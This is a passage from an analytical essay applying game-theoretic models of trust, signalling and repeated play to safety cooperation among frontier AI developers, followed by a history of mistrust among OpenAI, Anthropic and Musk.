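In the previous section, four rivals who were each 80% likely to hold back had a 41% chance of all doing so. That would be enough for a company with a d of 1, but too little for one with a d of 4. Two companies with the same opinion of their rivals could therefore make opposite choices.

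If the group can tolerate one careless member, so that any four of the five are enough, the trust needed in each also falls, from 0.92 to about 0.77. The leading companies might therefore gain more by working out which laggards they can safely ignore than by trying to persuade all of them.

These calculations treat rivals' decisions as independent, but rivals share investors, regulators and news. Suppose there is a 0.75 probability that Congress looks ready to punish careless developers. If it does, each rival cooperates with probability 0.98, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.2. Overall, each rival cooperates with probability 0.785. If their decisions were independent, the probability of all five cooperating would be 0.30. Because they all respond to Congress, it is 0.68, just above the threshold of 0.67. If all five always made the same choice, trusting each at 0.67 would be enough.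 When rivals' choices are linked this way, a company may learn more by studying what they all respond to than by studying each rival.

The link between companies' choices can also be negative. If four companies hold back, the fifth may see an unusually good chance to take the lead. Each of five rivals could then be 92% likely to cooperate, while the chance that all five would was only about 60%. Private assurances wouldn't reveal this, because each company might be describing what it would do if at least one other were still racing.

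A rival's choice may also depend on the company's own. Askell and colleagues note that if the rival can see what the company has done before choosing, two probabilities matter: how likely the rival is to answer care with care, and how likely it is to answer carelessness with carelessness. Suppose the rival in the two-company example always matches carelessness. Defecting then gives the company 4, so it should cooperate if it thinks the rival is at least 40% likely to match care. This threshold doesn't depend on c, so it applies even in a prisoner's dilemma. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect.

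### When the rival's preferences are unknown

The political scientist Andrew Kydd examined where an estimate like p could come from. His book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) is about states, but much of its reasoning also applies to companies. The website E-International Relations quotes his definition of trust as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation". Mistrust is the belief that the other side would rather exploit cooperation.

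In Kydd's models, a state doesn't know whether it faces a security seeker or an expansionist. A security seeker would rather match cooperation than exploit it, like the company with a T of 3, while an expansionist would rather exploit it, like the company with a T of 5. A security seeker cooperates if it is confident enough that the other side is also a security seeker, and how confident it must be depends on the payoffs, as p* does. If both sides were known to be expansionists, Kydd argues, any cooperation would depend on fear of punishment, not trust.

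Trust in Kydd's sense is a belief about what a rival prefers, whereas p is an estimate of what it will do. A rival that prefers mutual care may still fail to take care because its managers are disorganised or because it doubts the first company. Suppose a company is 80% sure that its rival is the careful type, and careful types take care 80% of the time. If exploiters never take care, p is 0.64, which is just too low for the company with a threshold of 0.67.

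Security seekers can also drive each other into an arms race if each takes the other's precautions as a sign of aggression. Kydd finds that such tragic spirals can occur even when both sides reason well, but that spirals involving at least one real expansionist are much more likely. He interprets the Cold War as a conflict between an initially trusting United States and a suspicious, possibly expansionist Soviet Union. This history illustrates the model but doesn't test it, since some version of the model would fit almost any course of events. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that companies race only because careful people misunderstand one another, as some of their suspicions may be correct.

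A company can raise a rival's estimate of its trustworthiness with a costly signal. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) shows that such signals work only if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual cooperation.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a two-round version of Kydd's game with real money. A benign player gets $1 if both players cooperate, $0.67 for defecting against a cooperator, $0.33 if both defect and nothing for cooperating alone. For a hostile player, the first two amounts are swapped. A benign player's threshold for cooperating in a single round is 0.5.

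Suppose each player thinks there is only a one-third chance that the other is benign. In a single round, even a benign player would defect. Suppose there is then a second round with the same payoffs, and players take first-round cooperation as proof that their partner is benign. Each player's expected total is as follows.

| | Cooperates in the first round | Defects in the first round |
|---|---|---|
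| Benign player | $0.89 | $0.78 |
| Hostile player | $0.78 | $0.89 |

A benign player gives up an average of $0.11 by cooperating in the first round. It gains an average of $0.22 in the second, because two benign players will by then have recognised each other. A hostile player would also gain $0.22 in the second round by posing as benign, but it would lose $0.33 in the first. Benign players therefore cooperate and hostile ones defect, so their first moves reveal their types.

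For the first round to build trust, its stakes must be high enough that a hostile player won't cooperate just to cheat when more is at stake, but low enough that a benign player will take the risk. With these payoffs, if each player thinks the other is one-third likely to be benign, the first round must be worth between two-thirds of the second and twice the second. If each thinks the other is only one-tenth likely to be benign, the range narrows to between 20% and 25% of the second. Kydd concluded that a suitable range exists however little trust there is at the start. By this reasoning, two developers who thought each other only 10% likely to be careful, and who wanted to slow down for three months, might begin with about three weeks.

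Kydd's example of successful reassurance is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. He took a series of steps to withdraw from Europe, many without waiting for the West to respond. Kydd argues that an expansionist would not have taken these steps, and that they eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers. The model explains how other states came to believe that Soviet preferences had changed, but not why those preferences changed.

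AI companies may find it harder to send such a clear signal. The cost of a delay depends on a company's intentions, its finances and how ready its model is. A rich exploiter might afford a month's delay that a careful but heavily indebted company could not. Rivals would have to allow for these differences before drawing conclusions about a company's type. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies should be willing to pay more to show credibly that they intend to cooperate. A careful company whose model isn't ready might lose little by delaying, so it might do better to choose another signal, such as opening the model to a rival's testers.

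### What people did in the laboratory

Kydd's conclusion contradicts offensive realism, a school of international relations whose members think states must assume the worst about each other. They say a signal safe enough for a benign state to send is also easy enough for a hostile one to copy. Yoder and Haynes wanted to find out whether real people behave as Kydd's model predicts or as offensive realists expect.

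The experiment involved 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University. In each game, the computer paired players at random and told each one their own type and the probability that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The stakes in the first round ranged from one-fifth to twice those in the second. After the first round, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type and said how sure they were. Each session had 24 to 43 games, and the experiment produced 8,046 observations in total.

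Costly signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign players accounted for less than 60% of first-round cooperation when the stakes in that round were lowest, but nearly 85% when they were highest. Observers became more trusting after seeing cooperation at higher stakes. Benign pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

Players cooperated much less often than the model predicts, however. Averaged over all three levels of trust, both members of a benign pair cooperated in the second round just over 40% of the time at the best stakes. When players knew their partner was two-thirds likely to be benign, the rate peaked at 54%, while the model predicts 100%. With trust at one-third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes.

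Excessive pessimism seems to explain part of the shortfall. Yoder and Haynes found that benign players defected in 43.4% of the first rounds in which cooperating was their rational choice, given how others were actually behaving. In one condition with high trust, cooperating was worth $0.91 on average and defecting $0.65. Among benign players who should have cooperated, those who defected raised their trust by 0.189 after seeing their partner cooperate, while those who cooperated raised theirs by 0.254. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators.

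If executives behave like these students, a company whose trust is above its threshold may still race. Executives have more negotiating experience and better advice, and Yoder and Haynes accept that experienced decision-makers might behave more as the theory predicts. But the students had an easier task, because they knew their own payoffs and the exact probability that their partner was benign, whereas a developer has to guess its rivals' types. They also played in pairs, so the results don't measure how much harder it would be for six companies to cooperate.

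### Choosing numbers for real companies

None of the payoffs used here come from measurements of real AI companies. Askell and colleagues use letters instead of numbers, and Yoder and Haynes chose their amounts to suit an experiment. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the race between states with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, and 2 and 0 when only one state races. Their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which contradicts their text, where a state does better to race if its rival races. If the 2 goes to the state that races, the threshold is only 0.11, so a state would hold back if it thought its rival had more than about an 11 percent chance of doing the same. The threshold in the earlier example for companies was 0.67. Both examples are assurance games, and their thresholds differ only because of the numbers chosen for illustration.

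The figures could vary as much within a single company if its executives disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose racing alone is worth 12 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if it ends in disaster, with a, b and d still at 10, 0 and 4. The threshold then depends on how likely an executive thinks a disaster is.

| Estimated chance of disaster from racing alone | Value of racing alone (c) | Trust threshold |
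|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8 | None: no trust is enough |
| 20% | 9.6 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 9 | 0.80 |
| 33% | 8 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 6 | 0.50 |

Two executives who put the risk at 10% and 25% are therefore playing different games, even if they agree about everything else. The first would race however much she trusted the rival, while the second would hold back if he thought the rival was at least 80% likely to do the same. In practice, a greater danger would also lower d, which would lower the threshold further.

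Because the payoffs are so uncertain, the threshold is more useful for reasoning about which changes would help than as an estimate. For example, better communication between companies might be enough in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues observe that any solution to the prisoner's dilemma also solves the assurance game, but not vice versa. A government that can't tell which game the companies are playing would therefore be safer choosing a penalty large enough for the prisoner's dilemma.

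Trust is also hard to measure. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (2025) points out that game-theoretic models often don't distinguish trust from cooperation. It defines trust as no longer checking a partner's actions once the partner has cooperated often enough. A company can cooperate with a rival it doesn't trust in this sense, for instance because it fears a fine, so an observer who saw only the cooperation would overestimate the trust between them.

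An observer who knows what a company expects of its rivals can still learn something about its threshold for cooperating from its choices. Suppose a developer's leaders say privately that each of five rivals is 90% likely to delay a release, and that they regard those decisions as independent. The chance that all five will delay is then about 59%. Suppose also that one defector would spoil the arrangement. If the developer delays its own release, its threshold can't be much above 0.59. If it goes ahead, its threshold may be higher, or it may be in a prisoner's dilemma and have no threshold.

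## What changes when rivals meet repeatedly, watch each other and share the danger

Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so a company that skips a test in March faces the same rivals again in June. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, this repetition can make it worthwhile for a company to be careful, because a rival can respond to its carelessness by being careless later.

Suppose a company earns 8 per period if it and its rival are both careful (a), 10 if only its rival is careful (c), 4 if neither is (d), and 0 if only it is careful (b). Both follow a strategy economists call a grim trigger, in which each starts out careful but stops for good once it notices that the other has stopped. A company that cheats earns 10 instead of 8 until its rival notices, and 4 instead of 8 from then on. Whether cheating is profitable depends on δ, the weight the company puts on the next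 period relative to the current one, and L, the number of periods before its rival notices.

Staying careful is worth a / (1 − δ) in total. Cheating is worth (c × (1 − δ^L) + d × δ^L) / (1 − δ). Care is therefore at least as good when

δ^L ≥ (c − a) / (c − d)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/6 = 1/3, so δ must be at least 0.33 if cheating is detected after one period and at least 0.76 if detection takes four.

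Even a patient company needs some trust, because its rival may never have meant to cooperate. Suppose δ is 0.9, and the rival either uses the grim trigger or drops care from the start. If cheating is detected after one period, taking care against a grim-trigger rival is worth 80 and dropping care is worth 46, a difference of 34. Against a rival that never takes care, the company loses 4 by being careful for one period. The trust threshold, the probability of a grim-trigger rival above which taking care is better, is 4 / (34 + 4), or about 0.11. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a low threshold, but the threshold rises as detection slows.

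| Periods before cheating shows | Lowest δ that sustains care | Trust threshold if δ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.91 | None: no trust is enough |

A delay raises the threshold because a cheat profits for longer and a careful company takes longer to find out that its rival is exploiting it.

The weight δ also depends on the chance that the competition will still be going in the next period. Some executives believe that whoever first automates AI research will pull ahead for good, and Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, comes close to this view. Suppose each period is a quarter of a year, and a company sure that the competition would continue would weight the next quarter at 0.98. If it sees a 10% chance each quarter that somebody wins outright, δ falls to 0.88. With a detection lag of four quarters, δ^L is 0.61, and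 care is still the better choice. If it sees a 25% chance, δ is 0.735 and δ^L is 0.29, so cheating is the better choice. A rival that knows the company expects an outright win this soon should trust it less, even if the company is wrong.

A known final date would be worse still. Neither company would have anything to lose by cheating in the last period, so both would cheat then. That would leave neither with a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

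The grim trigger is also fragile, because one false alarm ends cooperation permanently. Milder punishments can also deter cheating. If cheating is detected immediately, a single period of mutual carelessness deters it when δ is at least 0.5, since the company that cheats gains 2 now and loses 4 in the next period. If cheating takes longer to detect, the punishment must last longer.

### A race with no second chance

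*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that race only once to build the first powerful AI, so they have no future rounds to consider. Chance sets each team's capability between zero and a maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

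A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if a disaster happens, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, capped at 1. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, also capped at 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would cut its own safety to overtake it. With a maximum capability of 1, the chances of disaster are as follows.

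| | No capabilities known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Four teams, enmity 1 | 75% | 80% |

Disaster is more likely with more enmity, with more teams, or when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. If the maximum capability were 2 instead of 1, skill would decide more races, and two uninformed teams with an enmity of 1 would be fully careful.

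Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger rises as teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but when two teams' capabilities are drawn at random, the lead averages only a third of the maximum. Teams that know they are almost level give up nearly all their safety precautions. This is worrying for frontier developers, who can see from public benchmarks how close they are.

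Each team in this result correctly predicts how the others will choose and cuts its safety in response, so distrust plays no part. The teams also have no later round in which to respond, so news about a rival can frighten them without helping them deter it. In a repeated game, seeing quickly what rivals are doing helps teams keep each other careful. It also matters what a company sees, because a benchmark score shows how capable a rival's model is but not whether the rival skipped its safety tests.

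### Copying what works, and pledges with penalties

*To regulate or not* (2019), by Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, models a population of teams that race in pairs. Strategies that earn more tend to spread, and the model doesn't assume that developers calculate an equilibrium. Some teams always take safety precautions, some never do, and others decide based on what their rival does.

Careless teams move faster and save the cost of precautions, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models a race in which two teams split each round's market in proportion to their speed, so a careless team that moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one gets 60% of the market. The team that finishes the race first also wins a large prize.

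A simplified case shows when this produces a dilemma. Suppose the prize is so large that other earnings hardly matter, and careless teams move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Two teams of the same type each have a 50% chance of winning the prize. If both are careless, they finish sooner, so the prize is worth 1.5 times as much per round, reduced by the chance of disaster. A careful team that races a careless one gets nothing. The payoffs below are in units of the prize per round.

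| Chance that carelessness ends in disaster | Both careful | Careless against careful | Both careless | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.53 | Both do better if both are careless |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Assurance game, trust threshold 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Assurance game, trust threshold 0.43 |

In such populations, care tends to win out when it does better than carelessness against a rival equally likely to be careful or careless, that is, when its trust threshold is below one-half. At a disaster risk of 70%, carelessness therefore spreads, although every team would do best if all were careful. At a risk of 30%, a regulator who forced everyone to be careful would make the teams worse off.

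Regulators may not know which of these cases they face. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) therefore examines pledges between two teams, with a punishment for whoever breaks them. In the 60% case, a penalty of 0.2 would cut the reward for betraying a careful rival from 0.6 to 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 from keeping the pledge. The trust threshold would then be 0.5, and a penalty of 0.3 would bring it to zero. Teams in the 30% case could decline to pledge. An overview of this research, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports that such pledges produce high levels of whichever behaviour is best for the group. It adds that the conflict is much weaker when some teams have far more connections and influence than others, so there is less need to regulate.

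These results depend on teams trusting somebody to impose the penalty. Copying is also a doubtful description of how five or six companies behave when their leaders make a few very large decisions. In these models a disaster hurts only the careless team, but an escaped AI system could also ruin a careful rival.

### When a disaster would end both companies' profits

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, below 1. Whenever the more capable company's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. Each company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises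 and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises.

The companies might both race whatever happens, or they might pace, which here means developing capability only as fast as safety knowledge grows. If one is ahead when pacing begins, it can wait while the other catches up. Which of these can be stable depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level.

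- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing is stable and permanent joint pacing isn't.
- Between (1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α, both are stable.
- Above (1 − g) × α, pacing is stable and constant racing isn't.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. If both companies race instead of pacing, each moves faster by 0.5 and gains a net 1 for each unit of extra capability, so a hazard below 0.5 doesn't outweigh the gain. If the rival will race regardless, a company that slows down gives up the full 2 per unit, so it will slow down alone only if the hazard is above 1.

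At a hazard of 0.9, between the limits, the companies are again in an assurance game, where each prefers joint pacing to joint racing but wants to race if its rival does. If a company with a small lead waits for its rival to catch up and the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. It would have got 0.3448 by racing at once, so misplaced trust lowers its payoff by about 1.5%. Trust matters only between the two limits, because it can't help below the lower one and the companies don't need it above the upper one. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing.

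Fudenberg and Koh also examine a grim trigger, in which both companies pace until one departs from the plan, after which both race forever. As long as the hazard never rises above the upper limit, the grim trigger works whenever each company prefers joint pacing to joint racing. Neither company is tempted to cheat, because each sees the other's speed at once and so a cheat never gets a useful lead.

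Real companies can hide a model until they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before an internal model becomes public. A company that cheats can then race unseen during the delay and keep the lead it builds. Between the limits, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard and the example's other numbers, including a discount rate of 3, the longest tolerable delay is 0.61 units of the model's time at a hazard of 0.9 and 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. These units don't correspond to months, but the tolerable delay shrinks to about a seventh when the hazard falls by a third. Companies that think the danger is moderate would therefore need to see each other's internal progress almost immediately. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could make this possible.

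This seems to contradict the finding that information increases danger. The results differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, while companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see. Publishing capabilities could therefore help companies that have already agreed to match each other's pace and hurt those that haven't.

In a companion model by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only when a signal arrives. A company that has stopped is worse off the longer its rival takes to follow. It can therefore be an equilibrium for both companies to race for ever, because neither expects the other to stop and neither ever receives a signal that would change that expectation.

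*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models only two companies, which agree on the hazard and on how far safety knowledge has advanced. If they disagreed about the danger, they could again be playing different games. Safety knowledge also grows at the same speed however much the companies spend on it. On the other hand, the companies ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the companies considered some of that harm.

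### How much time a company has to respond

Detection is useful only if it comes early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses a pause between two countries, but the reasoning also applies to companies. In its example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race. A secret advance is not worthwhile if the chance of catching it in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. This is the same fraction, (c − a) / (c − d), that δ^L had to reach in the repeated game. At that threshold, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of succeeding.

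The longer a pause lasts, the faster a secret programme could catch up, because computing capacity keeps growing even if nobody cheats. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. The monitoring that deters cheating becomes more expensive, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, that point would come after 31.8 months.

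Closely matched rivals have less time. If the follower is six months behind but has as much computing capacity as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and in Gan's example no agreement can begin at the original price. OpenAI and Anthropic are less than six months apart on public benchmarks. If two equal rivals pause, one that cheats is ahead immediately, and monitoring can deter it only if it needs a substantial lead before the advantage becomes decisive. If it needs the lead that a year of full-speed work would give, the agreement lasts about 12 months.

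Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. Rival companies may also be easier to watch than rival countries, because a government can send inspectors to both companies.

### Why rivals only partly follow one company's restraint

A second paper by the same economist, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), looks at three developers racing towards AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing capacity to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps some value, and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5.

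Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer accepted it. If one rule bound all three developers, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough to justify the wait. A developer deciding for itself would need 0.75%, because it counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds. By waiting, it would also lose ground in the contest for the prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points and brings the total to about 8.3%.

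Developers who choose separately use half their computing capacity for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they use 0.06%, take 69 months, and have a 6% chance of catastrophe.

If one developer adopts the 0.06% share alone, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, achieving 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. Milder restraint does no better. If one developer cuts its share to 10%, the others cut theirs to 46%, and the chance of catastrophe is 68%, compared with 52% if all three cut to 10%.

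In the model, the rivals know the restrained developer will keep its word. But once it is nearly out of the contest, each of the other two has almost an even chance of winning the prize instead of one in three. Each then has more to lose from a catastrophe, though it can still lose the prize to the other. The reward for arriving a month earlier falls by only about a tenth, and the danger reduction that a developer demands for a month's delay falls from about 8.3% to 7.5%. Small acts of restraint may achieve even less. Rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing a little if the prize is large enough, and by speeding up if it isn't. In Gan's main example the prize is exactly at the boundary between these two responses, so rivals don't react.

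More trust in the restrained developer would therefore change nothing, because its rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would collapse, and that the White House Accord won't slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. An arrangement in which every developer published its capability findings immediately would do better, because nobody could get ahead and each would choose the same pace as under a common rule.

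The result depends heavily on the inputs. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by AI Futures, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three developers would choose to spend half their capacity on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a developer demands a reduction of 1.7% for a month's delay instead of 8.3%. More importantly for trust, each developer in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole race, so it can't slow down only if others do, or speed up to punish a cheat. The repeated game and Fudenberg and Koh's model rely on these responses. Gan's figures are therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when one company holds back unconditionally, but a poor guide to what happens when it offers to hold back only if others do.

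### Why direct deals are rare

Rivals could also bargain with each other to share computing capacity, data or research ideas. Kapelko (2026) argues in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* that such deals are rare because each takes a lot of work to set up. The two sides have to find complementary assets, settle who owns the results, write a contract without first revealing their secrets, and devise a way to check each other without a referee.

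Kapelko assumes these costs are high but doesn't measure them. His formal assumption is also too weak for his conclusion. He assumes only that the costs exceed some fraction of the joint gain, but by his own payoffs a direct deal loses money only if they exceed the whole gain. The explanation is more plausible for sharing computing capacity than for warning a rival about a security flaw, which takes little negotiation.

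Kapelko's remedy is a matchmaker that arranges the deals for a fee and spends the money on research into keeping AI under control. Because the deals make both companies faster, and so more dangerous, he sets the fee equal to the extra harm expected from the acceleration. Arranging more deals doesn't solve the problem if too much of this research also makes AI more capable.

Two companies that have met through the matchmaker might deal directly next time to avoid the fee. Suppose a deal is worth 50 to each company, each pays a fee of 5, and the matchmaker offers one deal per period. A company that evades the fee saves 5 once, but if the matchmaker expels it, it loses 45 in every later period. Evasion is then worthwhile only if the company values the next period less than 10% as much as the current one. If a deal comes up only once every ten periods on average, the company must value the next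 period at least 53% as much to be deterred. Kapelko thinks companies will value future periods highly, because a few developers are bound to keep meeting. That holds only while they expect the competition to continue. A company that expects somebody to win soon has much less to lose from expulsion.

| Model | What a company must believe or observe about its rival | What makes cooperation collapse |
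|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | The rival will answer care with care, and its lapses will show quickly | Slow detection, a known end, or a belief that someone will soon win for good |
| Single race (Armstrong and colleagues) | Rivals are few, or far behind | More teams, more enmity, or news that rivals are almost level |
| Evolving population with pledges | The rival has accepted a penalty that someone will impose | A penalty too small to outweigh the gain from cheating |
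| Shared disaster (Fudenberg and Koh) | At intermediate danger, the rival will pace too, and its internal progress is visible | Low danger, or models that stay hidden too long |
| Pause between countries (Gan) | A secret advance will probably come to light in time to answer it, or often enough to deter it | Growing computing capacity, costly monitoring, or closely matched rivals |
| Contest for a prize (Gan) | The same limit on speed binds every rival | Any developer's freedom to choose its own speed |
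| Paid matchmaker (Kapelko) | The rival also expects many more deals | Few future deals, or fees that pay for more capable AI |

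## Companies founded in breakaways, and staff who changed employer

The models take a company's trust in its rivals as given and mostly leave out its sources. Some of the trust or mistrust among frontier developers comes from people having worked together. Elon Musk and Sam Altman were among OpenAI's founders, Dario Amodei worked there for more than four years before he founded Anthropic, and researchers have moved between the companies ever since.

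This history could hurt or help safety cooperation. People who knew a rival's leaders well may have concluded that those leaders were unreliable. But former colleagues may also help companies judge one another accurately, so that a careful company gets the trust it deserves. Much depends on why people left. In their letters and interviews, they use "trust" to mean confidence in someone's honesty and motives, which is broader than an estimate of whether a rival will hold back.

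### OpenAI's founders and Google

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes this and similar messages, which Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made public. The two men and their co-founders announced OpenAI, then a non-profit, in December 2015.

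They worried most about control. Musk wrote that a victory for DeepMind would be bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He feared that Demis Hassabis could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to create a dictatorship. Musk also says that Larry Page, Google's co-founder and once a close friend, didn't take AI safety seriously enough. According to The New York Times's reconstruction of their argument, Page thought that people would eventually merge with machines, that many kinds of intelligence would compete, and that the best would win. If that account is right, Musk and Page understood each other well but wanted different things.

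On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at the new laboratory "massive counteroffers" to try to kill it. OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 and asked its founding staff for a personal promise to ignore such offers.

Musk had invested in DeepMind, but neither he nor Altman had worked there, so their distrust was based on conversations and reputation. They responded by founding another competitor, which makes a disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

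### Musk's departure from OpenAI

By 2017 OpenAI's founders suspected one another of wanting the control they had feared Google would get. They agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars for computing, but fought over who would run it. OpenAI (2024) published correspondence from the dispute while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it chose the evidence, but much of it is in Musk's own words. He wanted more than half the shares, the chief executive's job and the right to appoint four of the first seven directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and that his influence would fall to a quarter as the board grew to about 16 members.

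Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the co-founders, nearly accepted Musk's terms. But on 20 September they wrote that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want it, but had shown them during the negotiation that it mattered greatly to him. Musk had argued that their ability to leave protected them. They replied that once the company was close to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual in it.

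Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over. He would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, since otherwise he was "just being a fool" by paying for them to create a start-up. Each side expected the other to exploit it once the money or the technology arrived. In January 2018 Musk said OpenAI was on a path to certain failure against Google and proposed merging it into Tesla, his car company, but the staff didn't want to work there. He resigned in February, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, and founded xAI five years later. Altman said in December 2024 that he felt "tremendously sad" about the rift but that Musk's lawsuit was about business: "He's a competitor and we're doing well" (quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*).

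Brockman and Sutskever's letter also criticised Altman. They wrote that they hadn't been able to "fully trust" his judgements because his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. Both kept working with him, but six years later Sutskever voted to dismiss him, and Brockman resigned in protest at the dismissal. They had much the same experience of Altman but reached opposite conclusions, so a single insider's verdict is a poor guide to what insiders in general think.

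### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and about a dozen colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020. In his November essay, Amodei gives the race to the top as the reason for founding Anthropic. He gave a more personal reason in a June interview, saying there was no point in arguing "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026).

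The Wall Street Journal's 2026 investigation of the split focuses more on personal conflicts than on safety policy. According to The Decoder's summary, Amodei's differences with Brockman began in 2016, and he lost trust in parts of the leadership during the upheavals of 2017 and 2018. Amodei, a key figure behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, apparently tried to minimise Brockman's influence over them. He also felt that colleagues denied him recognition and kept him out of important meetings.

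In 2020, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. According to Hvylya, another executive came in and said he knew nothing about this, Altman denied having made the accusation, and the siblings began shouting at him. To Vima, which carried the Journal's report, mentions both safety concerns and "personal wounds".

According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, Amodei would stay at OpenAI only if he reported directly to the board and never worked with Brockman again. OpenAI refused both conditions. Neither would by itself have changed how OpenAI tested or released its models. The conditions suggest that Amodei had lost confidence in particular people, though he may have thought that safety depended on who had authority.

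OpenAI's public reply was friendly. In its December 2020 announcement, the company said the group expected to focus more on research than on products, and Altman said he looked forward to a "collaborative relationship" with them.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, under a mostly new board.

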